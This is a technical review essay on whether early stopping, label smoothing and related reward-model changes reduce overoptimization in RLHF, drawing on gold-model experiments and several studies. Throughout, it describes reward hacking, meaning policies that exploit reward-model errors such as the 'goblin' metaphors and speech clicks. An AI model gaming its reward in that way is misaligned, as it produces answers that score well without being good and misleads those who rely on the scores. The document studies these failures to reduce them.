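# Does deliberately underfitting or smoothing a reward model reduce its exploitability?

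## How reward models are trained, exploited and measured

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. Developers train it on records of which of two answers a person or another AI model preferred, then use its scores to improve a language model, which researchers call the policy. The best-known form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A "judge" is any model that scores answers, including a reward model.

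A reward model's score is an imperfect substitute for human judgment, which is too expensive to collect for every answer. Optimizing a policy hard enough against this score eventually produces answers that score well without being good. Overoptimization is the stage at which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

Several proposed remedies are based on the intuition that the reward model distinguishes too sharply between responses. They include training it for fewer steps, softening its labels, averaging it with other reward models, and flattening or rounding its scores, all of which should leave the policy less to exploit. To test this, we need to know exactly what the reward model learns, how a policy is optimized against it, and what measure is used in place of true quality.

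### From comparisons to scores

Each record in a comparison dataset holds a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The record doesn't include the reason, so a reward model that has learned "longer answers are better" fits it as well as one that has learned facts about South Africa.

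To turn such records into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden positive strength and sets the chance that answer a beats answer b to a's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives

P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

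If two responses have the same score, each is equally likely to be preferred. A score gap of 2.2 means the higher-scoring response has a 90% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 4.6 means 99%. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only gaps matter, so adding 100 to every score changes no probability.

In practice the developer takes a pretrained language model, attaches a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjusts the weights to minimize the cross-entropy loss

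L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the language model's internal features stay fixed, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

Much of the case for smoothing starts from the target this loss sets. The label gives the chosen answer a target probability of 1, but σ equals 1 only when the score gap is infinite. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a source of overfitting in reward models. The loss is 0.105 at a gap of 2.2, 0.010 at 4.6, and 0.001 at 6.9. Widening the gap always lowers the loss, but by less each time.

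An unlimited reward gap between two answers is harmless only if the preference is certain. Suppose ten annotators compare the same two answers and split seven to three. The gap that best fits their labels is log(7/3), or about 0.85. But most datasets have only one label per pair, which can't show whether ten annotators would have split seven to three or all agreed. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) works out the consequence for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Treating the single label as certain drives the implied gap to infinity and the policy's probability for the rejected answer to zero, however strong the penalty for drifting from its starting point. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes the same drift of preference probabilities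 toward 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models.

Replacing the target of 1 with a softer target q makes the optimal score gap Δ finite. The loss becomes −q·log σ(Δ) − (1 − q)·log σ(−Δ), which is lowest at Δ = log(q/(1 − q)), or about 2.2 for q = 0.9.

Actual reward models don't produce infinite scores either. The same weights score every pair, so conflicting records limit how far each can push the scores, and training ends after finitely many steps. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to train for one epoch (a single pass through the data) to avoid overfitting. Many reward models are therefore already stopped early, and the practical dispute is about how much further to limit the fit.

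### Two ways to push on a judge

The simpler kind of optimization pressure is best-of-n: draw n answers from the policy, score them all, keep the highest. No weights change. The other kind is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drift, so that the policy maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

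Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_ref the model it started from. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π/π_ref). Its unit with natural logarithms is the nat, and it is zero when nothing has changed. The coefficient β sets the price of drift. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the known exact solution:

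π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β).

Under this formula, the optimal policy multiplies the original odds between any two answers by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their scores. A gap of 2.2 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer by about 9 when β = 1, and by about 81 when β = 0.5. An overconfident reward model, which produces larger gaps, therefore shifts the optimal policy more strongly toward higher-scoring answers. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so halving them all doesn't change which answer it picks.

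The distance best-of-n travels also has a formula. Rank all possible answers by score and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single draw lands anywhere with equal chance, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), which crowds toward the top. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000 this is 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. For n = 60,000 it is only about 10 nats, because each additional nat requires roughly 2.7 times as many draws.

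Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression is an upper bound, although papers had quoted it as an equality for years. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true distance never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats. The formula is close to exact when each answer is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one. This is usually true of long free-form text but not of multiple-choice answers.

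### Exploitation in the wild

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a mild and unusually well-traced case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. Staff compared training outputs that contained the words with outputs for the same task that didn't, and one reward signal stood out, a signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets it scored the creature outputs higher. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, and the habit then spread to responses without that setting. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data. (The post doesn't specify what kind of judge produced the signal.)

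Investigators could solve this case because the word "goblin" is easy to count. Most exploitation can't be identified by a single word, so detecting it requires a second measure of quality that the policy isn't optimizing.

### The gold-model experiment

Human ratings would be the natural second measure, but scaling curves require too many of them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model in place of the human raters, and this design has become the standard experimental setup for studying the question.

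A 6-billion-parameter reward model played the part of true human preference, the "gold" model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and the team held back 10% of the pairs for testing. On the rest they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score throughout. The gold score first rose and then fell. With d = √KL as the measure of distance, two curves fit the results:

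- best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α_bon − β_bon·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α_RL − β_RL·log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. (These β coefficients are unrelated to the penalty β above.) The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α_bon/(2β_bon) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α_RL/β_RL − 1). Its slope is infinite at the origin, so the team doesn't trust it there. They chose the best-of-n form after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. That is good evidence for the shape, though d only rises from about 2.4 to 3.2 over that range.

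The coefficient α is the initial benefit of optimization, and β is the rate at which that benefit erodes. Gao and colleagues tie each to a version of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are both normally distributed, selecting for high proxy scores also selects for high noise. The expected gold gain is then the proxy gain times Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)), or half the proxy gain when the two variances are equal. This "regressional" effect makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy score. It can slow the rise in the gold score but cannot make it fall.

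They attribute the fall to the "extremal" effect, in which optimization pushes answers outside the range the proxy was trained on, where it no longer tracks quality. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data but stop being better at some length beyond it. They interpret this effect as captured mostly by β, which shrank steadily as reward models grew. That interpretation rests on fitted curves, and they didn't measure the two effects separately. The distinction matters for smoothing because noise and breakdown outside the training range may need different remedies.

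The experiment also showed that KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the peak and to pass it. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting quality, and a small, targeted change can alter behavior a lot.

These were GPT-3-era models. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) reran the design at a larger scale to find out how the best attainable gold gain depends on the amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. Their theory predicts that the best attainable gain grows like √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The measured peaks follow √log M closely, although log M fits about as well for the smallest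 proxy.

Their upper bound holds no matter how one fits the reward model to the data. Within their theory, which treats answer qualities as independent draws from a normal distribution, smoothing can at most bring a reward model closer to that bound.

### What a gold model leaves out

The main weakness of the 2022 experiment is that it treats the gold model's scores as the truth, even though the gold model makes errors of its own. In one example, the prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which the gold model scored at −0.34, a textbook case of exploitation. But with n = 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the right answer. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their setup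 can't capture is the mismatch between labels and actual human intent.

They also warn that reward models may be correlated. Their gold model and proxies all descend from GPT-3, and a blind spot shared by both never shows up as an error. Aouad and colleagues reduce this worry somewhat by using a Llama-based gold model with Qwen proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is deliberately much larger than the proxies, to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

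The lack of label noise is a more specific problem for studies of smoothing. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) acknowledges that model judgments are more consistent than human ones, and in the 2022 design they are perfectly consistent. Softened labels partly protect against wrong labels, so a test without wrong labels may underestimate their benefit. Aouad and colleagues ran a noisy version, in which 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, and found the same growth pattern with a slightly looser fit. They left human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

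Exploitation is also usually measured with averages, by comparing mean proxy and gold scores. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that this comparison misses disagreements among the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones a policy moves toward.

### Four things called smoothing

The word "smoothing" covers at least four different changes, and evidence for one of them often gets quoted in support of another.

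Softened labels and shorter training both tend to shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores. For example, its predicted probability that one answer is better than another might fall from 99% to 80%. The ranking of answers may not change.

When a reward model's scores change slowly with the answer, two nearly identical answers get nearly identical scores. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a failure of this property as a pair of answers within distance δ of each other whose scores differ by more than K. A reward model can have such pairs even if the score differences between nearby answers are small on average.

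**Flatness in weights** means that a small change to a network's parameters barely changes its loss or reward. The network can be the reward model or the policy, and flatness in one is a separate claim from flatness in the other. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is about the policy's weights. It argues that a policy at a flat maximum is unlikely to be near a sharp drop in the scores, but the argument also requires the reward to vary smoothly with the answer.

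Coarser scoring gives equal scores to answers that are about equally good. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes two abilities of a reward model. Discriminative ability is the chance that it scores the better of two answers higher. Specificity is the chance that it scores two equally good answers within ε of each other. If true quality is continuous, exact ties never occur, and ordinary accuracy measures only discriminative ability. A reward model can then rank every unequal pair correctly and still give slightly higher scores for an irrelevant feature, which a policy can learn to exploit.

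These changes can conflict. Rounding scores to whole numbers makes them coarser but also creates sudden jumps at the rounding thresholds. Dividing every score by ten shrinks the gaps between scores but keeps their order, so best-of-n selects the same response.

### Equal pressure

"Early stopping" can also refer to either the policy's training or the reward model's. Stopping the policy early limits how far it moves along the gold curve, while stopping the reward model early produces a different reward model and so possibly a different curve. The KL penalty acts like stopping the policy early. Gao and colleagues found that it made the gold score level off sooner without raising the gold score reached at any given distance, though they suspected this result was sensitive to training settings. They ran their other reinforcement learning experiments without the penalty.

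A more robust reward model is easy to confuse with weaker optimization pressure in an experiment. Halving all of a reward model's scores while keeping the KL penalty coefficient β fixed gives the same optimal policy as keeping the original scores and doubling β. That policy drifts less from the starting model and exploits the reward model less. A researcher who compares the policies trained on the original and halved scores will conclude that the second reward model is more robust, although only the optimization pressure has changed.

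Low exploitability isn't enough by itself, because a reward model that gives every answer a zero is impossible to exploit but useless. The test is whether a smoothed reward model leaves true quality higher than a fully trained one, given the same comparisons, starting policy, optimization method and distance from the starting policy. In terms of the fitted curves, smoothing has to raise α or lower β. If it only slows the policy's movement along the same curve, it may still help a developer who can't see the gold score and doesn't know when to stop, but so would a larger KL penalty or a shorter policy run.

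## The case for stopping training early and softening the labels

A reward model trained until it fully fits its data can produce a very large score gap from very little evidence. If a kind of answer appears in only one comparison and wins, nothing in the data limits how high its score can go, and a policy trained on the scores will produce more answers of that kind. Early stopping and softened labels may protect against this exploitation, depending on which gaps they shrink.

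### One comparison against a thousand

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) make the argument with a toy problem in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. A prompt has three possible answers, called arms, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare arms 1 and 2 a thousand times and arms 1 and 3 only once. They choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so arm 1 wins each comparison with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73.

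The thousand comparisons produce about 731 wins for arm 1 and 269 for arm 2, and fitting them gives the correct gap of log(731/269), or about 1.0. But with probability 0.27, arm 3 wins its single comparison, and the full fit then ranks it infinitely far above arm 1. A policy that maximizes this score always picks arm 3 and gets a true reward of zero.

The risk grows with the number of rarely tested answers, because one lucky win can be enough to mislead the policy. If ten different arms each meet arm 1 once, the chance that at least one of them wins is 1 − 0.73^10, or about 96%. Zhu and colleagues restate the standard result that the full fit converges to the true rewards as the data grow, provided every pair keeps a fixed share of the comparisons. Their explanation of overoptimization therefore requires data that are both limited and uneven.

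Real preference datasets rarely repeat a pair of answers, so for language models it makes more sense to count features than arms. Suppose only one answer in the dataset ends with a poem, and that answer won its comparison. A reward model can fit that record perfectly by giving closing poems a large bonus, since no other record contradicts it. The policy can then raise its reward by ending every answer with a poem.

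### Why stopping early works on this example

Zhu and colleagues prove that if all arms start with equal scores, one step of gradient descent gives each arm a score proportional to its net wins (wins minus losses). When arm 3 has won its comparison, the net wins are about +461 for arm 1, −462 for arm 2 and +1 for arm 3. Arm 1 therefore scores far above arm 3, whose lucky win barely raises its score.

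Early stopping can be less extreme than that. Suppose each step moves the scores by 0.001 times the gradient of the summed loss. The gap between arms 1 and 2 comes within 1% of its correct value after about nine steps. Arm 3 doesn't overtake arm 1 until about step 600, and by step 10,000 it leads by only about 2.5. Stopping between steps 10 and 600 therefore produces a reward model that ranks arm 1 highest and accurately estimates the well-tested gap between arms 1 and 2. Gradient descent fits patterns that recur in the data before those that appear only once, which is the best theoretical argument for stopping early.

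Net wins are a crude measure of quality, though. An answer that wins 550 of 1,000 comparisons has +100, while one that wins all ten has +10. Early stopping also pulls rarely tested answers toward the middle of the scale rather than the bottom. If arm 3 had lost its only comparison, it would have −1 and still rank far above arm 2, although the two are equally good. If most well-tested answers in some region are poor, an early-stopped reward model will score the untested ones higher.

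### What uniform softening leaves in place

By contrast, a full fit to the same data with smoothed labels of 0.9 and 0.1 limits arm 3's lead over arm 1 to log 9, or about 2.2, but still ranks arm 3 first.

With a KL coefficient β of 1 and a uniform starting policy, the optimal policy picks arm 3 about 86% of the time. Its average true reward is about 0.10, compared with 0.33 for picking at random. Smoothing also shrinks the correct gap between arms 1 and 2 from 1.0 to 0.78. It adjusts every label the same way, regardless of how many comparisons support it.

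A penalty on large scores handles the example better. Add (λ/2)Σr² to the summed loss, where r runs over the three scores. At the minimum, every arm satisfies

λ·r = actual wins − predicted wins,

where the predicted wins are those the fitted scores imply. Arm 3 has only one win, so the right-hand side is below 1 and its score can't exceed 1/λ. Arms 1 and 2 have hundreds of wins each, so a tiny mismatch between actual and predicted wins is enough to hold their scores apart. Arm 1 regains first place once λ exceeds about 1.5. At λ = 5 the scores are about 0.44, −0.55 and 0.12, and the gap between arms 1 and 2 is still 0.99. The resulting policy picks arm 1 about 48% of the time, compared with 58% under the true rewards.

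Softening therefore has to depend on how much evidence there is, as it does with early stopping and the score penalty but not with uniform label smoothing.

### Labels that soften as training goes on

Iterative Data Smoothing, the method Zhu and colleagues propose, softens each label separately. It starts from the usual targets of 1 and 0. After each round of training on the current labels, it replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the reward model's own predicted probability:

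new label = (1 − w)·old label + w·σ(score gap).

Suppose w = 0.7, the value they use for language models. If the model gives the chosen answer a 60% chance of winning after the first round, the label falls from 1 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. If the model gives it 95%, the label falls only to 0.965, so records the model already fits easily keep nearly hard labels.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the benefit to how quickly a pair's scores change relative to its labels. If the pair has many comparisons, its scores reach the observed win rate before its labels have moved much, but if it has few, its labels soften before its scores have moved far.

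In the three-arm setting, the method is nearly equivalent to the score penalty. Let y be a record's current label, p the model's prediction and η the step size for the scores. In each small round, the record moves the scores apart by η(y − p), and its label falls by w(y − p). An arm's final score is therefore η/w times the total decrease in its records' labels. Training settles when every label equals the prediction, and that total then equals the arm's actual wins minus its predicted wins. This is the penalty condition above, with λ = w/η.

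Zhu and colleagues prove in an appendix that all scores become equal if the method runs to convergence. They assume that as the label on an arm's wins falls to y, the label on its losses rises to 1 − y. In the algorithm they print, both labels move toward the same predicted probability, so the result doesn't apply to that algorithm.

Iterative Data Smoothing was tested on simulated bandit arms and then on language models. The simulation had 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 arms. Ordinary training overoptimized, and so did a "pessimistic" rule that subtracts a margin of uncertainty from each score. Subtracting a finite margin doesn't help much when the score can grow without limit. Iterative Data Smoothing reached the best reward, though on a single random seed.

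The language-model test follows the gold-model design. A 6-billion-parameter gold model relabeled Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels, once in the ordinary way and once with their method. They then optimized a 125-million-parameter policy against each reward model using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with a very small KL coefficient of 0.001.

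Under ordinary training, the reward models' held-out loss began to rise after one or two epochs. With Iterative Data Smoothing, it fell and then leveled off. The gold score of policies trained against the ordinary reward models fell after a few thousand steps, while it kept rising for policies trained against the smoothed models. On a second dataset, of Reddit summaries, the two kinds of reward model had similar held-out loss and accuracy, but the policies trained against them still differed greatly in gold score.

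For both methods in this comparison, Zhu and colleagues used the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so training of the ordinary reward model was also stopped early. That model still led to overoptimization. The experiment is therefore evidence for adaptive labels, but evidence against the simpler advice to stop training when validation loss is lowest.

The three-arm example suggests why that advice can fail. Held-out comparisons come from the same uneven mix as the training data, so only about one in a thousand involves arm 3. By step 10,000 the reward model ranks the wrong arm first by 2.5 points, yet its expected held-out loss is only about 0.001 above the lowest possible value of 0.58. Held-out loss mostly measures errors on common answers, so it can miss errors on rare answers that a policy can exploit.

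The experiment doesn't rule out weaker optimization pressure as an explanation. Zhu and colleagues describe the decline in terms of training steps, so some of the advantage could come from a policy that had moved less from its starting point. The models are also tiny by current standards.

### Softening labels that are wrong

Wrong labels are a second source of trouble, besides having too few accurate ones. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for wrong labels in the same Anthropic dialogue data, a set of about 170,000 comparisons. They trained ten reward models, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, on the same comparisons in different orders. For each comparison, they averaged the ten score gaps and called the result preference strength.

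The average was negative for about a quarter of the training records, meaning that the reward models on average scored the answer the annotator had rejected higher, even after training on that label. GPT-4's judgments on validation data suggest that the reward models were usually right. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, but on only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

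Wang and colleagues then trained new reward models on separate slices of the data. The effect of softening varied a great deal between slices:

- On the tenth of the data with the lowest preference strength, where most labels were probably wrong, softening them reduced the damage. So did flipping them.
- On a slice with preference strength near zero, softening had almost no effect.
- On the tenth with the highest preference strength, ordinary training drove the loss quickly to zero while validation loss rose. Soft labels prevented this and clearly improved validation performance.

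The result for the strongest preferences is the best evidence here for softening itself, because few of those labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues think that these pairs contain simple surface patterns, and that if a reward model can reach near-zero loss on them, training won't push it to learn anything more general. The result for pairs with preference strength near zero fits the theory less well. Softening should have helped there too, because hard labels misrepresent evenly matched answers most severely.

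The reinforcement learning runs omitted the KL penalty to expose differences between reward models. They compared ordinary reward-model training with four variants: flipping suspect labels, adding a margin that demands wider reward gaps for stronger preferences, combining flipping with the margin, and combining softened suspect labels with the margin. Under the ordinary and margin-only reward models, the policy's KL divergence rose sharply late in training and fluctuated. Under the three that flipped or softened suspect labels, it rose linearly, and the perplexity of the policy's text (a measure of how unpredictable it is) stayed stable.

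These runs are weaker evidence about soft labels than they first appear, because none of them used softening without the margin. Flipping, which keeps every label at exactly 0 or 1, also stabilized training. In a separate analysis, flipping the lowest tenth of labels made the reward model's predictions move to the extremes in about half as many steps. A more confident reward model can evidently give stable training if its labels are right.

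GPT-4's comparison of the policies' responses to 100 harmful prompts and 100 ordinary requests supports the same conclusion. All four variants, including the margin-only one, which widens score gaps, clearly beat ordinary training on the harmful prompts but improved less on the ordinary requests.

### Soft targets that carry information

If the data record more than which answer in each pair was preferred, a developer can use the extra information to set how soft each label is. Kim and colleagues use data in which GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 10. They set the target probability for the better answer to σ(γm), where m is the difference in ratings and γ is a constant tuned on validation data. With γ = 0.5, for example, a one-point difference gives a target of 0.62 and a four-point difference gives 0.88.

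They trained reward models of 2 billion and 7 billion parameters with these targets and with ordinary labels, then used them for best-of-n sampling. GPT-4 graded the chosen answers on MT-bench, a chat benchmark. With the ordinary reward models, the scores peaked at n = 64, then dipped slightly at n = 256 for the smaller model. The scores kept improving with the graded targets.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so smaller gaps between scores alone can't explain this result. The graded targets must have changed which answers ranked highest. But these targets also contain more information than a choice of one answer over another. That information comes from GPT-4, which also graded the final answers, and it could have improved the reward model even if the targets weren't soft.

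Kim and colleagues also compared graded targets with uniform label smoothing, though they used DPO instead of a reward model. The 7-billion-parameter policy scored 7.40 with hard labels, 7.53 with graded targets, and 7.12 with uniform smoothing at either 0.1 or 0.2. This fits the lesson of the three arms, that softening every pair by the same amount removes real differences along with false ones.

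Uniform smoothing has done better in speech. In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) worked on a text-to-speech system whose reward model classifies the emotion in a voice. The policy had learned to earn high scores with mouth clicks and harsh consonants. After they fine-tuned the reward model on 10,000 recordings with label smoothing of 0.1, its accuracy on three outside datasets rose from 66.0% to 66.8%, from 50.9% to 51.4%, and from 64.4% to 72.8%. They don't specify whether the baseline had the same fine-tuning without smoothing, so the recordings may account for part of the gain.

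Their policy test used human listeners, which is rare in this literature. Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated naturalness at 3.61 out of 5 for the policy trained on the original reward model and 3.81 for the one trained on the improved version. But the improved reward model had also been trained on mixed recordings and adversarially perturbed inputs, so the listening test can't isolate the effect of softer labels. Mixing had raised accuracy on the third dataset by another 9.5 points, more than smoothing had.

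### The one-epoch habit

Training reward models for a single epoch goes back to InstructGPT, the instruction-following model OpenAI described in 2022. According to Zhu and colleagues, the InstructGPT team found that a reward model's held-out loss could worsen after one epoch. Lambert notes that InstructGPT's recipe of supervised training, reward modeling and reinforcement learning was the accepted standard around the time ChatGPT appeared.

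A reward model's loss can rise without its accuracy falling. Suppose its confidence in every prediction goes from 90% to 99.9%. Each correct prediction then lowers the loss by about 0.10, and each wrong one raises it by about 4.6, so the average loss goes up if the model is wrong on more than about 2% of pairs. Error rates on human preference data are easily higher than that, because people often disagree about which response is better. *Secrets of RLHF* cites agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labelers.

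When the same team trained beyond one epoch, training accuracy kept improving, while test accuracy stalled and slipped a little. Scores rose noticeably at the end of each epoch, which is harmless in itself because only the gaps between scores matter. The average gap between chosen and rejected answers barely changed, contrary to what the three-arm example might suggest, although an average can't rule out a few extreme gaps.

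Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested the one-epoch habit more directly. They trained reward models for one, two and three epochs and scored them on a new benchmark, in which the model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the score rose from 60.0 to 63.5 with a second epoch, then fell to 61.9 with a third. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, it fell with each additional epoch, from 55.6 to 52.9 to 49.8. The right number of epochs depends on how far each step moves the weights, so one epoch isn't a fixed amount of fitting. Eight of their eighteen best reward models had trained for two epochs.

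They also used some of these reward models for best-of-16 and PPO, and measured the results on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. Four pairs of reward models, all based on versions of Tulu 3 (an open 8-billion-parameter model), differ only in training length.

| Training data and learning rate | Epochs | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu and Skywork, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 → 2 | 64.8 → 68.7 | 51.7 → 52.4 | 59.9 → 59.8 |
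| Skywork, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 → 2 | 65.6 → 66.7 | 49.2 → 50.0 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Tulu, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 → 3 | 60.0 → 59.9 | 52.2 → 51.2 | 60.1 → 59.6 |
| Tulu, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 → 3 | 55.6 → 49.8 | 51.5 → 48.0 | 60.7 → 60.2 |

Two further reward models with identical settings differed by 0.6 points in best-of-16 and 0.8 points in PPO, which indicates how much results vary by chance. The only best-of-16 difference far larger than this is the 3.5-point loss after three epochs at the high learning rate, where benchmark accuracy had also collapsed. In PPO, the longer-trained reward model did worse in all four pairs, but only one difference exceeds 0.8 points. Even if training length had no effect, all four differences would go in the same direction one time in eight.

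Malik and colleagues conclude that training for several epochs doesn't inherently hurt downstream performance, and their results support that for ordinary use, but the optimization pressure was mild. Best-of-16 moves at most about 1.8 nats from the starting policy. The PPO runs had a KL penalty, and each reported score comes from the run's best checkpoint. A policy that peaked and then collapsed would get the same score as one that stayed at its peak, so we can't tell from these results whether a reward model trained for less time would have resisted exploitation for longer.

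## The case for a better fit and wider training data

A policy exploits a reward model's errors, so the most direct protection is to reduce those errors on the answers the policy will move toward. On this view, deliberate underfitting makes the reward model easier to exploit, because it leaves errors that further training would remove.

The three-arm example therefore calls for more comparisons rather than early stopping. If annotators compare arm 3 with arm 1 eleven times instead of once, the chance that arm 3 wins most of them, and so still ranks first under a full fit, falls from 27% to about 5%. The ten extra comparisons give a rough idea of how good arm 3 is, whereas early stopping moves its score toward the middle of the scale whether it is good or bad.

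### Errors among the best answers

Some errors do far more damage than others, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work out mathematically. They assume that an answer's score depends only on its true quality, that the starting policy's answers are spread evenly in quality between 0 and 1, and that the scores have the same even spread. A reward model can then go wrong only by putting answers in the wrong order. The optimal policy with KL coefficient β weights an answer with score u in proportion to e^(u/β), so its average true quality is

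∫₀¹ q(u)·e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)),

where q(u) is the true quality of answers that score u. The KL divergence depends only on β, so every reward model in this comparison exerts the same pressure.

At β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores carries 63% of the weight and the bottom half less than 1%. The formula gives these average qualities for three reward models:

| Reward model | β = 0.1 (1.3 nats) | β = 0.01 (3.6 nats) |
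|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| Worst half in reverse order | 0.898 | 0.990 |
| Best fifth in reverse order | 0.846 | 0.810 |

Scrambling the worst half of the answers costs almost nothing. Reversing the best fifth produces overoptimization, since quality falls as the pressure rises.

Excellent answers are rare in data drawn from an ordinary policy, and gradient descent fits rare patterns late. Early stopping may therefore prevent the reward model from learning the distinctions that matter most here. But the assumption that scores depend only on quality excludes a common kind of exploit. If a reward model gives a bonus to answers that end with a poem, two equally good answers can get different scores.

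Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics instead of trained reward models. GPT-4.1 wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, and a smaller model checked which of them an answer met. They then had GPT-4.1 refine the criteria by identifying what distinguished two strong answers. On general prompts, a policy trained with the original rubrics beat a reference model, Qwen3-8B, 31.3% of the time. Refinement on a pair of good answers raised this to 33.5%, on a pair of better answers to 36.8%, and on four diverse pairs of better answers to 39.7%. GPT-4.1 also served as the gold model, judging the final answers. The gains fit the theory, although each refinement also gave the smaller model more information of every kind.

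### Larger models, more comparisons, more epochs

The best-known evidence for this side comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained proxy reward models of different sizes on the same 90,000 comparisons. Policies optimized against the larger models reached higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every size, so the larger models' whole advantage appeared as a smaller β, the rate at which the benefit erodes.

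A larger network can fit the same data more closely, so if a close fit were enough to make a reward model exploitable, the larger ones should have done worse. But larger networks also start with better features from pretraining, so a developer can't use this result to decide how long to train a particular network.

They also varied the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. To check whether the small datasets did poorly only because they allowed too few training steps, the team ran four epochs on 2,000 comparisons, which takes as many steps as one epoch on 8,000.

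| Comparisons | Epochs | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.655 |

Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while the three additional epochs left it unchanged. The unchanged score is mild evidence against the idea that extra passes over the same data make a reward model easier to exploit.

The evidence is mild because these reward models had learned so little. A model that gives both answers a 50% chance on every pair has a loss of 0.693. A calibrated model that is equally confident in every pick needs to be right only 57% of the time to reach 0.684. Held-out loss was also still falling slightly after four epochs, whereas the advice to stop early applies to reward models whose held-out loss has stopped improving or begun to rise.

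Gao and colleagues hypothesized more generally that two reward models with equal held-out loss are equally robust, whatever mix of model size and data produced that loss. They plotted held-out loss against the gold score at best-of-1,000 and found what they call weak evidence for this. If the rule held for every way of training a reward model, underfitting could never help, since by definition it leaves a higher loss than further training would.

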